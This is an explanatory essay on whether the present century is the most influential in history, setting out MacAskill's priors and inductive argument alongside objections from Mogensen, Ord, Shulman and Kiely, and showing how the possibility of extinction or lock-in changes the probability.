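# Is This the Most Influential Century? How Extinction and Lock-in Change the Answer

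## What it means for a century to be the most influential

Some philosophers hold that people alive now can do more to shape humanity's long-run future than people at any other time. This view is called the hinge of history claim, after a phrase of the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. It matters most to those who accept longtermism, the view that we should judge our actions mainly by their effects on the very long-run future. The claim is less likely to be true if humanity lasts for millions of centuries and stays free to change course, because this century would then have far more rivals than if humanity died out soon.

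### Parfit's three statements

Parfit made the claim at least three times over three decades, and William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) collects the statements. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the part of moral theory that deals with future generations the most important part, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." Science and technology had changed the world faster in the last two centuries than ever before, he argued, and people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could spread across the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said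 it now seemed fairly likely to him that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case, only humans could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and the present might be the critical period for the whole universe.

Parfit hardly argued for any of this. MacAskill notes that in print Parfit simply asserted the claim while discussing other things. The 2015 talk gives one short argument, that human history might end soon in many ways, the simplest being a large asteroid, and that the danger will ease once people have settled other planets. This explains why a species on one planet is fragile, but it doesn't compare the twenty-first century with the twenty-fourth, as an argument about this century in particular would have to.

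Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries, perhaps three or five hundred years. MacAskill chose to test a stronger claim, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, because the timing affects what altruists have reason to do now. If influence will peak in a hundred or a thousand years, they have a reason to save for that time. They have a reason to act at once only if the peak is now. A reader could therefore accept Parfit's claim and still reject the claim about this century.

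### Two definitions of influence

"Most important" is vague, and MacAskill has made it precise in two closely related ways. The first is in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Suppose you have one extra unit of resources to give to a longtermist altruist, who must spend it on direct work rather than invest it. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give the unit to an altruist living at that time. Money is a poor unit for comparisons across tens of thousands of years, so MacAskill uses a megajoule of stored, usable energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

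In the later chapter he defines the influence of a time directly, as the expected good that someone can do at that time by spending a unit of resources without investing it. (The expected good of an act is the average of the good its possible outcomes would bring, weighted by their probabilities.) The definition fits into a model by Philip Trammell, in which the good that altruists do at a time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns to further spending fall off, and influence, which is a scale factor for the opportunities at that time. The two definitions can give different results where many altruists are already at work. On the 2019 test, crowding lowers influence because others have already taken the best opportunities, whereas in Trammell's model crowding is part of the separate factor for falling returns.

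MacAskill also allows influence to differ between people alive at the same time. A farmer in the rural Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make a century influential, so he asks whether we are among, say, the million most influential people ever. Influence also depends on what people can do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to, was highly influential in this sense despite changing nothing.

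### Influence and total importance

Influence in this sense differs from a period's total importance, which is how much of humanity's long-run future is settled then, regardless of what any one person could do about it. MacAskill's example is that the twentieth century may have been more important than the seventeenth, but had five times as many people alive. If, for illustration, twice as much depended on the twentieth century and everyone alive had an equal share in the outcome, one person in the seventeenth century would have had two and a half times the influence of one person in the twentieth. Real influence is never divided so evenly, but a populous century can still settle a great deal while leaving each person in it with little say.

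The researcher Carl Shulman, replying under MacAskill's 2019 post, similarly argued that founding a field of research does far more good per person than enlarging it by one per cent once it exists. He thought 1960 was quite plausibly a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work directly on long-run risks to humanity, because the relevant fields were much less crowded.

A time is influential only if something large is still undecided and people are in a position to know what to do about it. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have redirected the entire human future but had no means of finding this out. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential. A later century with less at stake could therefore be more influential if its people understand much better what would help. Suppose you think you have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right use for some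 resources, and that a later person will have an 80 per cent chance. If the right choice is worth one unit of good and the wrong choice nothing, the resources are worth 0.6 units in your hands and 0.8 in theirs. Passing them on would then be worth a loss of up to 0.2 units.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out a problem with this part of the definition. MacAskill measures expected good by our present probabilities, so past people's ignorance did not reduce the good they could have done in expectation, but only kept them from knowing about it. Bad moral beliefs raise the same problem, since they make people less likely to pick the best option without making that option any worse. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good as they understood it, and then judging that choice by our probabilities. On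 this reading, the hunter-gatherer's moment is again pivotal without being influential, which seems to be what MacAskill wants.

### Spending now or investing for later

MacAskill built his definitions around a choice that altruists face: use money or time now, or invest it so that someone can use it later. A longtermist loses little by waiting, because if civilisation may last for billions of years, two centuries are a tiny fraction of the future. Meanwhile, the money grows. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, it would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. Leaving aside losses and falling returns, a unit spent today would therefore have to do more than 17,000 times as much good as a unit spent then to justify not waiting. Even as a share of the world economy, the investment would grow sevenfold if the return exceeded economic growth by one percentage point. This creates a presumption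 in favour of investing, and an unusually influential present is one of the few things that could overturn it.

The risk of losing the money may be too large to ignore, though. In the discussion under the post, MacAskill argued that a small donor can earn at least 2 per cent a year, and that the yearly chance of losing the fund, whether to theft or to successors with worse values, should be lower than that. One commenter doubted that the risk was so low. The little data available on individuals suggested that their values drifted away at 11 per cent a year in one group and 18 per cent in another, and few institutions founded on firm values seemed to have kept them for a century. If these cases are a good guide to the risk for a fund, altruists may have reason to spend now even in a century of no special influence.

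The line between spending and investing is also somewhat unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but he seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen finds no principle that explains the difference. Investment cannot simply mean acting for a distant payoff, because then everything longtermists do for the far future would be investment. Mogensen adds that a trend in influence cannot by itself settle whether to spend or invest. If the good that people can do by investing has always risen in step with the good they can do by spending, then rising influence gives no reason to wait.

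MacAskill concluded in the chapter that the present is probably not the most influential time, and that this helps the case for investing. He later told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that detailed reasoning about how particular changes work had been predicting events better than his own appeals to broad historical trends. He now thinks the next five or ten years are a special time, partly because AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once.

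### Decisive events and the two comparisons

Extinction and lock-in are decisive events, after which nobody can alter humanity's long-run course and no later century can be the most influential. Extinction is the end of humanity with no successors who carry on its history. Lock-in is a state in which later people cannot change the values or institutions they live under, or who controls resources, however much they may want to. Many people treat extinction as the only decisive event. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses the common objection that the effects of our actions disappear over long enough periods. People who raise this objection often believe that extinction is an exception, but lock-in would be one too if it can happen.

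Claims about the most influential century also differ in which centuries they compare. The all-time claim compares this century with every other, past and future, while the forward-looking claim compares it only with later ones. The two comparisons can easily give different answers. In a comment on the 2019 post, Max Daniel wondered whether the most influential times were prehistoric population bottlenecks, when there may have been as few as 2,000 people and any one person's actions could have shifted the odds of human survival. If he is right, the all-time claim is false, but this century could still be more influential than any later one. Because the all-time claim implies the forward-looking claim, the forward-looking claim is at least as probable, and Shulman thought it substantially more probable.

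Only the future matters when choosing between spending and investing, because nobody can send money to the past. Mogensen insists on this, and MacAskill largely agrees, though he adds that past centuries are useful evidence about how influence changes. Gregory Lewis suggested narrowing the comparison further, to the times a donor today can hope to reach, which might mean the next thousand years or so. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is much more plausible than the original but still thinks it unlikely. He also warns against ruling out longer transfers altogether, since a fund that survived longer than a thousand years might hold a significant fraction of the world's wealth.

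### Splitting the probability

The chance that this century is the most influential is easier to think about in parts. The tool for this is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. A picnic may be very likely to go well given sunshine and unlikely to go well given rain. Its overall chance of going well is then the average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of weather is. Mathematicians call this the law of total probability, and Mogensen applies it to the hinge of history by averaging over the number of people still to come. One can also average over what happens to humanity this century:

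$$P(M) = P(E)\,P(M \mid E) + P(L)\,P(M \mid L) + P(N)\,P(M \mid N)$$

Here *M* is the claim that this century is the most influential, *E* is extinction this century, *L* is lock-in this century, and *N* is neither. The upright bar means "given". For the sum to be correct, the three cases must cover every possibility without overlapping. A century could contain both lock-in and extinction, for instance if a regime made its rule permanent and later killed everyone. To avoid overlap, such a century counts under whichever event came first.

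The first product is the chance that humanity dies out this century, multiplied by the chance that this century is the most influential if it does. The second factor depends heavily on which centuries we compare this one with, because after extinction no later century could be more influential, but an earlier one could still have been. It also depends on whether anyone could have reduced the risk, because a risk that nobody can lower gives people no influence, however high it is.

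After lock-in, there are still later centuries, perhaps a vast number of them, but the people in them have little left to decide. How much this strengthens the case that the present century is the most influential depends on how firm the lock-in is and whether people alive now could have affected which values or institutions became permanent.

The last product covers the future in which humanity survives the century with its course still open, so all later centuries remain candidates for the most influential. MacAskill starts here from a uniform prior, which gives each of *n* centuries a 1/*n* chance before any specific evidence. He also includes a vast future population in the hinge claim itself, so extinction this century drops out of his sum. Mogensen objects that this changes Parfit's claim.

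None of the three products can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the largest of them. Anyone who thinks the hinge of history claim is almost certainly false must therefore think that all three products are tiny. Showing that this century would be unlikely to be the most influential in a long and open future is not enough, even if that future is the most likely of the three.

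## If humanity has a long future and nothing is settled this century

The sceptic's case is strongest if humanity gets through this century with its course still open and then lasts for millions of centuries more. MacAskill argues that the hinge of history claim starts with a tiny probability, and that the evidence is too weak to raise it far. He adds that influence has been growing for centuries and will probably keep growing, which would put the peak in the future.

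### The uniform prior

MacAskill derives his starting probability from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption. Before weighing any specific evidence, you should reason as if chance had picked you from all the observers in your reference class, which is roughly the group of people you might have turned out to be. If *m* of the *n* people in the group have some property, your prior probability of having it is *m*/*n*. Mogensen illustrates the rule with a party. If the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests and you know nothing else, you should be 20 per cent confident that you are one of them. Only one guest can be the one the host admires most, leaving ties aside, so your chance of being that guest is 1 in 20. Treating centuries in the same way gives the uniform prior:

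$$P(\text{this century is the most influential} \mid n \text{ centuries}) = \frac{1}{n}$$

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated *n* by taking a trillion years, roughly when the last stars will form, as the end of time and giving civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, so the expected number of centuries to come is at least 0.01 per cent of that, or a million, and he set the prior at 1 in a million. He thought this too low in one respect, because people in later centuries have fewer future people left to affect. But even if only the first tenth of civilisation's history could contain the most influential century, the prior rises only to 1 in 100,000.

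William Kiely, a commenter, found a mistake in this calculation. The same method would give each of the ten billion possible centuries a 1 in a million chance, and those chances add up to 10,000 when they should add up to 1. The mistake is averaging the number of centuries before dividing 1 by it. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to last ten centuries or a million. The average is about 500,000 centuries, which gives a prior of about 1 in 500,000. The correct method is to average 1/10 and 1/1,000,000, which gives about 1 in 20.

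MacAskill accepted the criticism. In March 2020 he restated his prior as 1/*n* on the assumption that civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and he limited the discussion to futures in which *n* is enormous. On this version, 1 in a million is the right starting point only if civilisation lasts a million centuries, so it isn't the overall probability that this century is the most influential.

The 2022 chapter counts people instead of centuries. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars, and if people settled 0.1 per cent of them at the same density, the total would be about a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of these is

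$$\frac{10^{6}}{10^{24}} = 10^{-18}$$

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. If there are only a hundred trillion people to come, the figure is 1 in 100 million, which is about the chance of winning a lottery.

People disagree about whether this rule suits a property like "most influential". The rule works well for being the funniest person in Scotland, because nothing about funniness favours people born early. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks influence is different and prefers a prior that falls over time. Another commenter noted that, under a uniform prior, it would have seemed very unlikely that humanity would both invent farming and reach the Moon in its first million years. The reply was that these are firsts, which naturally bunch up near the start, whereas the most influential century is a maximum, like the year with the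 most people named Steve. MacAskill added that nobody knows how important these firsts are compared with what is still to come. He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he treats this as evidence to weigh after setting the prior.

### Why the claim is suspicious as well as improbable

A low prior is not enough to refute a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet when you see the cards laid out in a jumbled order, you are right to believe it. MacAskill argues that the hinge of history claim is more like dealing the deck in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit. That order is exactly as improbable as any other, but it could also be explained by nobody having shuffled the cards. Suppose you thought there was only a one in a million chance that the dealer had forgotten to shuffle a new deck.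 That is still far more likely than 1 in 10^68, so you should conclude that the dealer forgot.

Someone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever may have reasoned badly. Concluding that this is the 1,047th most influential century would not raise the same doubt. The strength of this argument depends on how reliable people are at judging the importance of their own time, and MacAskill thinks they are unreliable. Present events are vivid, while future technologies and institutions are unknown. Over two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want the world to do more about extinction risk, as MacAskill does, also have a motive to overstate it. In his 2019 post, he adds that people often exaggerated the dangers of new technologies, including trains and bicycles, though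 he admits that these are only anecdotes.

People have also wrongly dismissed signs that their time was special. One commenter pointed out that Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed how many inventions were recent but explained this away. Lucretius thought the world was young, and Newton seems to have thought that comets regularly wiped out intelligent species, so humans were merely making up for lost time. MacAskill replied that such cases don't support the hinge of history claim, because the evidence against it is how often people wrongly believe their time is special. According to another comment, people may for most of history have seen themselves, correctly, as part of a stagnant or cyclical process that nobody could change. If so, false alarms have been rarer than MacAskill supposes, although the commenter had no data either.

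In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Robert Wiblin raised the further worry that someone with a low enough prior could watch an official about to start a nuclear war and still conclude that the scene was a hallucination. MacAskill answered that strong evidence can overcome a very low prior. He thinks a president deciding what goes into the first human-level AI would have such evidence, but he doesn't think anyone has it now.

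### How much evidence the claim would need

The standard measure of evidence here is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines it differently, as the odds after seeing the evidence, but his figures fit the usual meaning.) Multiplying the odds you started with by the Bayes factor gives the odds you should end with:

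$$\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(\text{not } M \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}$$

Moving from a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most influential to a probability of 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of roughly 10,000. Starting from 1 in 100 million, it takes about 10 million. A randomised controlled trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments that this century is special are informal and concern events that haven't happened. They don't rest on data or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them closely. MacAskill doesn't see how they could be thousands or millions of times as strong as such a trial.

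The comparison with trials is less damaging than it looks, because a barely significant trial is weak evidence, while ordinary observations, such as seeing how a deck of cards was dealt, often have enormous Bayes factors. The strength of the evidence here depends on how often people would find such arguments convincing if they were false, which MacAskill estimates in the 2019 post. He supposes that people at the most influential time would certainly have seeming evidence of it, and guesses that people at other times would have it in about one century in a hundred. He considers this generous to the claim, since people could have thought their time decisive during the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution or the world wars. The Bayes factor is then 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. If ten centuries in a hundred had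 such evidence, the result would be about 1 in 10,000.

MacAskill's final figure in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he called "very made-up and very unstable". He told Wiblin and Harris that it already takes into account several general facts about the present. We live early in history, few people yet share the longtermists' concern for the far future, and economic growth is unusually fast. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a given amount of resources is a larger share of the total than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy. A message can also reach almost anyone immediately, while one sent to the nearest star system would take four years.

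MacAskill said these facts matter so much that it makes little difference whether the prior is one in a million or one in a trillion. In a larger future our early position is more unusual, so it should also change our estimate more. But the facts don't single out this century. MacAskill thinks people may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and even if they spread through the solar system, a message sent at light speed would cross the asteroid belt's full diameter in about an hour. If you were certain that the most influential century would fall within the next 10,000 years but had no idea when, you would give each century a 1 per cent chance, which is the top of his range. One commenter's estimate was somewhat lower. Starting from a mixture of simple priors and assuming a large future, he gave the next ten centuries together about a 2 per cent chance of containing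 the peak, and thought it more likely than not that the peak had already passed.

### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's other argument is inductive and doesn't depend on priors. If influence has been rising because knowledge and opportunities have grown, and both keep growing, then the people we could pass resources to will have more influence than we do.

MacAskill gives the example of a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose from piles of straw. Nobody then knew about the threat from asteroids or supervolcanoes, or could have done anything about it. He gives even more weight to moral beliefs. Educated Europeans of the time accepted slavery and thought women and people of other races had a lower moral standing, so their charitable priorities would have been very different from ours. MacAskill would rather this person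 had saved their charitable money for us.

MacAskill thinks we can also spend better than people in 1920 or 1970 could, though that comparison is closer. The idea of nuclear winter dates from the 1980s, and population ethics, which concerns the value of bringing more people into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. There are still large gaps in what we know, such as how likely civilisation would be to recover from a great disaster and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous amount of good. People who fill these gaps should be able to spend better than we can. This isn't a reason to wait forever, because learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

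As a check, MacAskill also looks at how well people could help their own contemporaries. He suggests that these opportunities have improved even as the world has grown richer, since in 1920 there were no cheap life-saving medicines for the very poor, and in 1970 donors could not have reliably told which aid programmes would succeed. Shulman draws the opposite lesson from global health, because eradicating smallpox did far more good for its cost than the programmes that donors fund today, when the field has more donors. They disagree partly because Shulman counts what a donation could achieve, whereas MacAskill also asks whether the donor could have found the opportunity.

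Mogensen thinks it is surprising that influence should rise at all, because causes work forwards in time and people in 1600 helped to bring about everything that we can now do. Influence can still rise under MacAskill's definition because it leaves out investment, and whatever past people achieved by shaping our opportunities and goals can count as investment. The argument therefore depends on the line between spending and investing, which is unclear. MacAskill grants that people in 1600 may have had one excellent opportunity to shape lasting values, through religious institutions. If every lasting change in values counts as direct spending, 1600 may have been a very influential time and the upward trend is in doubt.

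The argument also depends on Mogensen's revised definition of influence, because under MacAskill's wording, ignorance would not make people in 1600 less influential. MacAskill can adopt the revision, so this problem is less serious for him than the unclear boundary of what counts as investment.

Mogensen also notes that MacAskill supports his trend mainly by arguing that we are more influential than everyone before us, and says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in, say, 1300. The self-sampling assumption gives the claim about us a low prior too, so MacAskill's two arguments are in tension.

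The part about moral progress is especially open to doubt. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that there are only moral fashions. Recent societies would then seem better than distant ones only because they think more like us. MacAskill says in his 2019 post that much depends on what moral values are. If they are whatever a person cares about, a Victorian had good reason to act at once, however ignorantly, rather than leave money to later people with different aims. The case for waiting is stronger if there are moral truths that later people will understand better.

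Shulman disputes the trend itself. He argues that 1960 may have been a better time than today because founding a neglected field has high returns. He compares these to the gains of people who start companies, who can do extremely well only before everyone agrees on what the company is worth. Similarly, if the whole world one day has good values and knows how to act on them, one more altruist will add very little.

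He also thinks that people in 1960 knew enough to act. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers of computing had already discussed the possibility of human-level AI, and people had worried about engineered plagues since early in the century. A movement that took extinction seriously could have developed the theory of AI safety and made biological arms control much more effective.

MacAskill conceded to Wiblin and Harris that these dangers were knowable in the 1950s, but he still thinks an altruist then should have saved their resources for later. Such a person would probably have worked on nuclear war, and Ord estimates that AI is about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity's future. In the 1980s the same altruist might have turned to nanotechnology, which now seems less urgent. MacAskill also expects new neglected fields to appear, so later altruists will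 have their own chances to be early. Shulman had already replied to part of this, since he expects each new longtermist to achieve less as the movement grows. Neither has measured whether returns fall faster than knowledge improves. The inductive argument is therefore fairly strong for 1600, when people knew so little, but much weaker for 1960.

### Later periods that could be more influential

If the most influential century is still to come, MacAskill thinks the reason is probably something nobody has thought of yet, but he names some possibilities. A future world government might adopt a constitution that lasts indefinitely, or one that shapes how a later lock-in happens. A final world war could leave a single global culture, whose values would depend on who won. One religion might also displace atheism and all other religions.

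His most developed example is the settlement of other solar systems. Governments might auction them off, much as the United States bought the Louisiana territory in 1803 for 15 million dollars, or about 250 million in today's money. That land is now almost a quarter of the country. Nations might instead race or fight for other solar systems. Settlement would probably bring benefits only after a very long time. Most buyers would care much less about such distant benefits, so patient altruists could buy enormous influence cheaply. The settlement of other galaxies might offer a similar chance.

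Shulman objects that these later periods would have far larger populations. If settling other galaxies is about as likely to be decisive as settling the solar system, but involves billions of times as many people, a unit of resources will achieve much less then. He concludes that the later period is not a realistic candidate for the most influential. MacAskill agrees that influence tends to be greater when the population is small, but thinks this conclusion is too strong. If nobody can predictably improve the far future until people have computers the size of solar systems, then influence before that point is close to zero, however few people share it.

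He also suggests a later period in which a few million survivors rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. Someone who saved for that time might have extraordinary influence. But a nuclear war would probably destroy the savings too, so the reply in the discussion was that messages left for the survivors, or insurance that pays out after a disaster, might work better than an ordinary fund.

### The next thousand years

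MacAskill thinks it helps very little to weaken the claim from "this is the most influential time" to "this is an enormously influential time." Being one of the ten most influential centuries is ten times as probable as being the most influential, which only raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. And if a later century is more influential, altruists may do better to save their resources for it.

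Limiting the comparison to the next thousand years, as Lewis suggested, makes a much greater difference. That period has only ten centuries, so the uniform prior for this one is 1 in 10. MacAskill states the restricted claim in terms of people, which makes it look far less likely. If 100 billion people live during that period, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000.

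These two figures are consistent. Suppose this century has ten billion people and all of the million most influential are among them. A randomly chosen person alive this century would still have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in that group, and a tenth of that is 1 in 100,000. Most of the improbability therefore comes from who you are. Only a factor of ten comes from when you live, and that is the only factor a donor needs when choosing between centuries.

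*Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* makes a similar calculation for shorter periods. If altruists should do most of their spending in one 20-year period out of the next 1,000 years, the prior probability that the period is now is 1 in 50. This is low enough to justify some scepticism. But evidence with a Bayes factor of about 50 would raise the probability to about one half, and the prior alone might be enough reason for an altruist to spend something now.

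MacAskill's better reply is that the general facts in favour of the present, such as humanity living on one planet, apply almost equally to the next few centuries. They are a reason to expect the most influential time to fall within a few thousand years, but not to expect it now. Evidence that it is this century would have to come from particular dangers or technologies, and the case against would have to rest mostly on the inductive argument.

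Lewis added that weak evidence may be the best anyone ever gets. If nobody can become more than about 1 per cent confident of living at the most influential time, altruists who wait for greater confidence will never spend. MacAskill agreed that they shouldn't wait for certainty. But he thought people in 50 or 100 years would quite possibly be just as confident that they were living at the most influential time, so he favoured spending some resources now and saving the rest.

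### What the sceptic's case assumes

The very small priors apply only if the later centuries exist. MacAskill openly assumes they will, because he thinks altruists' choices matter most in futures where humanity survives for a very long time. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was not entirely comfortable with how his prior deals with extinction, and that if humanity goes extinct soon, people alive today could easily be the most influential ever.

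Suppose humanity lasts for a million centuries. A prior of 1 in a million is then reasonable only if people also still have something important to decide in most of them. Some of MacAskill's own candidates, such as a permanent world constitution, would leave later generations unable to change course. If such a constitution took effect in the tenth century from now, only about ten of the centuries to come would be serious rivals for the most influential, yet the uniform prior would still divide by a million. MacAskill's chapter doesn't correct for this. In Trammell's model, the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in is part of the rate at which altruists discount the future, so MacAskill leaves it out of his measure of influence.

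## If humanity goes extinct this century

The sceptic gets tiny priors by dividing by an enormous number of centuries. If humanity dies out this century, there will be no later centuries of human history, which leaves far fewer to compare this one with. How much this raises its chance of being the most influential depends on whether the comparison includes past centuries and on whether anyone could have prevented the extinction.

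### The rivals that remain

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If this century is the last, a uniform prior gives it about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the most influential of all time. That is 500 times the 1 in a million chance that the same prior gives if humanity lasts for a million centuries.

Most of those 2,000 centuries had very few people. In the discussion under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord suggested measuring history by lifetimes completed instead. He estimated that about one in 20 people who have ever lived are alive now, which would make this century roughly a twentieth of human history. Mogensen takes 100 billion as a cautious figure for everyone who has lived so far and 7.7 billion for the present generation, which puts that generation's share just under 8 per cent. The whole century's share is somewhat larger, because it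 includes people who have died since 2000 and people not yet born. Another commenter counted years of life rather than lives and got a share between a fourteenth and a seventh.

These shares are estimates of the chance that the most influential person lives in this century. Any one person's chance of being among the million most influential is again far lower, at most 1 in 100,000 using Mogensen's figure for past population. MacAskill agreed in the discussion that the case for counting people is strong.

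Past centuries may be less likely to be the most influential than the uniform prior suggests. In his inductive argument, MacAskill claims that we have more influence than anyone before us, and Mogensen points out that MacAskill therefore can't rely much on influential people in the past to argue against the hinge of history claim. If the inductive argument is right and humanity goes extinct this century, this century is the most influential of all time, because every earlier century had less influence and there are no later ones. Rising influence normally counts against the hinge of history claim, but it supports the claim if extinction comes soon.

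The prehistoric population bottlenecks are a possible exception. Daniel suggested that one person living then might have shifted humanity's chance of survival by more than 0.1 per cent, but he doubted that this made such people influential in MacAskill's sense. One of his examples was the group, perhaps only 70 people, that first settled North America. The most useful thing any of them could have done was probably something ordinary that they would have done anyway, such as helping to hunt a bison, so an altruist in their place would have added almost nothing.

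If this century is humanity's last, no later century can be more influential, so it ranks first by default in the forward-looking comparison. This conclusion requires no estimate of influence and would hold even if nobody alive could do anything of lasting value.

### Ord's objection that the prior proves too much

Ord argued that if the next century were humanity's last, it would be no surprise at all if this century or the next turned out to be the most influential of all time. He added that this strictly depends on whether people could influence the extinction, but he thought most people would grant that they could.

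He used this claim to attack MacAskill's prior. He made the argument in words, but it is easier to check in symbols. Let *X* be extinction or permanent lock-in within the next hundred years, and let *M* again be the claim that this century is the most influential. *M* can be true with or without *X*, so it is at least as probable as *M* and *X* together:

$$P(M) \ge P(M \text{ and } X) = P(X)\,P(M \mid X)$$

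Dividing by the last factor gives an upper limit on the probability of *X*:

$$P(X) \le \frac{P(M)}{P(M \mid X)}$$

Suppose that *M* has a probability of 1 in a million, and that it would have an even chance of being true if *X* happened. The probability of *X* can then be no higher than 2 in a million. Someone could reach this reassuring conclusion just by adopting a rule for setting priors, without knowing anything about weapons, diseases or politics. The problem remains even after weighing the evidence, as MacAskill did in 2019. His final estimate for *M* was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which still means that the probability of *X* can be no higher than 0.2 to 2 per cent.

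Ord therefore thought that MacAskill's method "proves too much". He compared it to Bostrom's thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother testing two rival theories because reasoning about the number of observers has already shown which is right.

The table gives the highest extinction risk consistent with a 1 in a million probability for the hinge of history claim. This limit depends on how likely this century is to be the most influential if humanity dies out.

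| Comparison | Chance that this century is the most influential if humanity dies out in it | Highest possible extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| All-time, counting every century equally | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All-time, counting by lives | about 1 in 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| All-time, with an even chance for illustration | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Forward-looking | certain | 1 in a million |

A sceptic might accept the first limit, but the last is very hard to believe. MacAskill puts the yearly risk of an asteroid collision at about 1 in 100 million, or roughly 1 in a million per century. He thinks humanity would probably survive even a major collision. But if such a collision were certain to kill everyone, asteroids alone would account for the whole limit, leaving no room for any risk from war or disease.

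### Are the two claims about different things?

Before Ord pressed this objection, MacAskill had already said that they were assigning priors to different propositions. Ord's was that an extinction or lock-in event will happen this century, and MacAskill's was that he lives at the most influential time. A rule that treats possibilities as equally likely can give contradictory answers when applied to several propositions at once, so MacAskill wanted to use it for only one.

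He gave two reasons for choosing his own proposition. First, exactly one person is the most influential, however many people ever live, so he knows how often the property occurs in every possible population. Second, his proposition bears more directly on what to do. Even if a lock-in event were likely this century, altruists should still save their resources for later people if only those people could affect what happens.

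The two propositions are different, but their probabilities have to be consistent. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century and a 1 in a million chance that this century is the most influential. You must then think that, if humanity does die out this century, the chance that this century is the most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. That is a fiftieth of the chance you would give it by picking one of the 2,000 centuries at random. MacAskill can hardly think that, because he believes we have more influence than people in the past. In the forward-looking comparison, the two probabilities are inconsistent.

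Ord also found a conflict within MacAskill's original calculation. MacAskill had derived his prior of 1 in a million by giving civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. That assumption leaves open what happens in the other 99.99 per cent of cases, so it is consistent with, say, a 50 per cent chance of extinction in the next century. But the prior seems to rule out any such risk. Ord didn't consider this objection decisive, but he thought this was the part of MacAskill's argument most likely to fail.

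### Averaging over how long humanity might last

Mogensen gives a general formula for the correction that Kiely made to this calculation. Let *N* be the number of centuries from this one to the last, counting both. If you knew that *N* was some number *n*, the self-sampling assumption would give this century a 1/*n* chance of being the most influential of them. You don't know *N*, so you should average these chances, weighting each by the probability of that value of *N*:

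$$P(M) = \sum_n \frac{1}{n}\,P(N=n) = \mathbb{E}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

𝔼 stands for the expected value, so the prior is the expected value of 1/*N*. The 2019 calculation instead used 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. The correct figure is always at least as large as the mistaken one, and the two are equal only if you are certain how long humanity will last.

The difference is greatest when a very short future and a very long one are both reasonably likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that ten million more will follow. The correct prior is

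$$\mathbb{E}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}001} \approx 0.1$$

or just over 10 per cent. The mistaken method gives about 1 in 9 million. The long future has almost no effect on the average of 1/*N*, but it almost completely determines the average of *N*.

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Kiely also gave a simpler reason why the original prior was too low. The most influential of the remaining centuries must come before humanity dies out, so the chance that it is this one is at least as high as the chance that humanity goes extinct this century.

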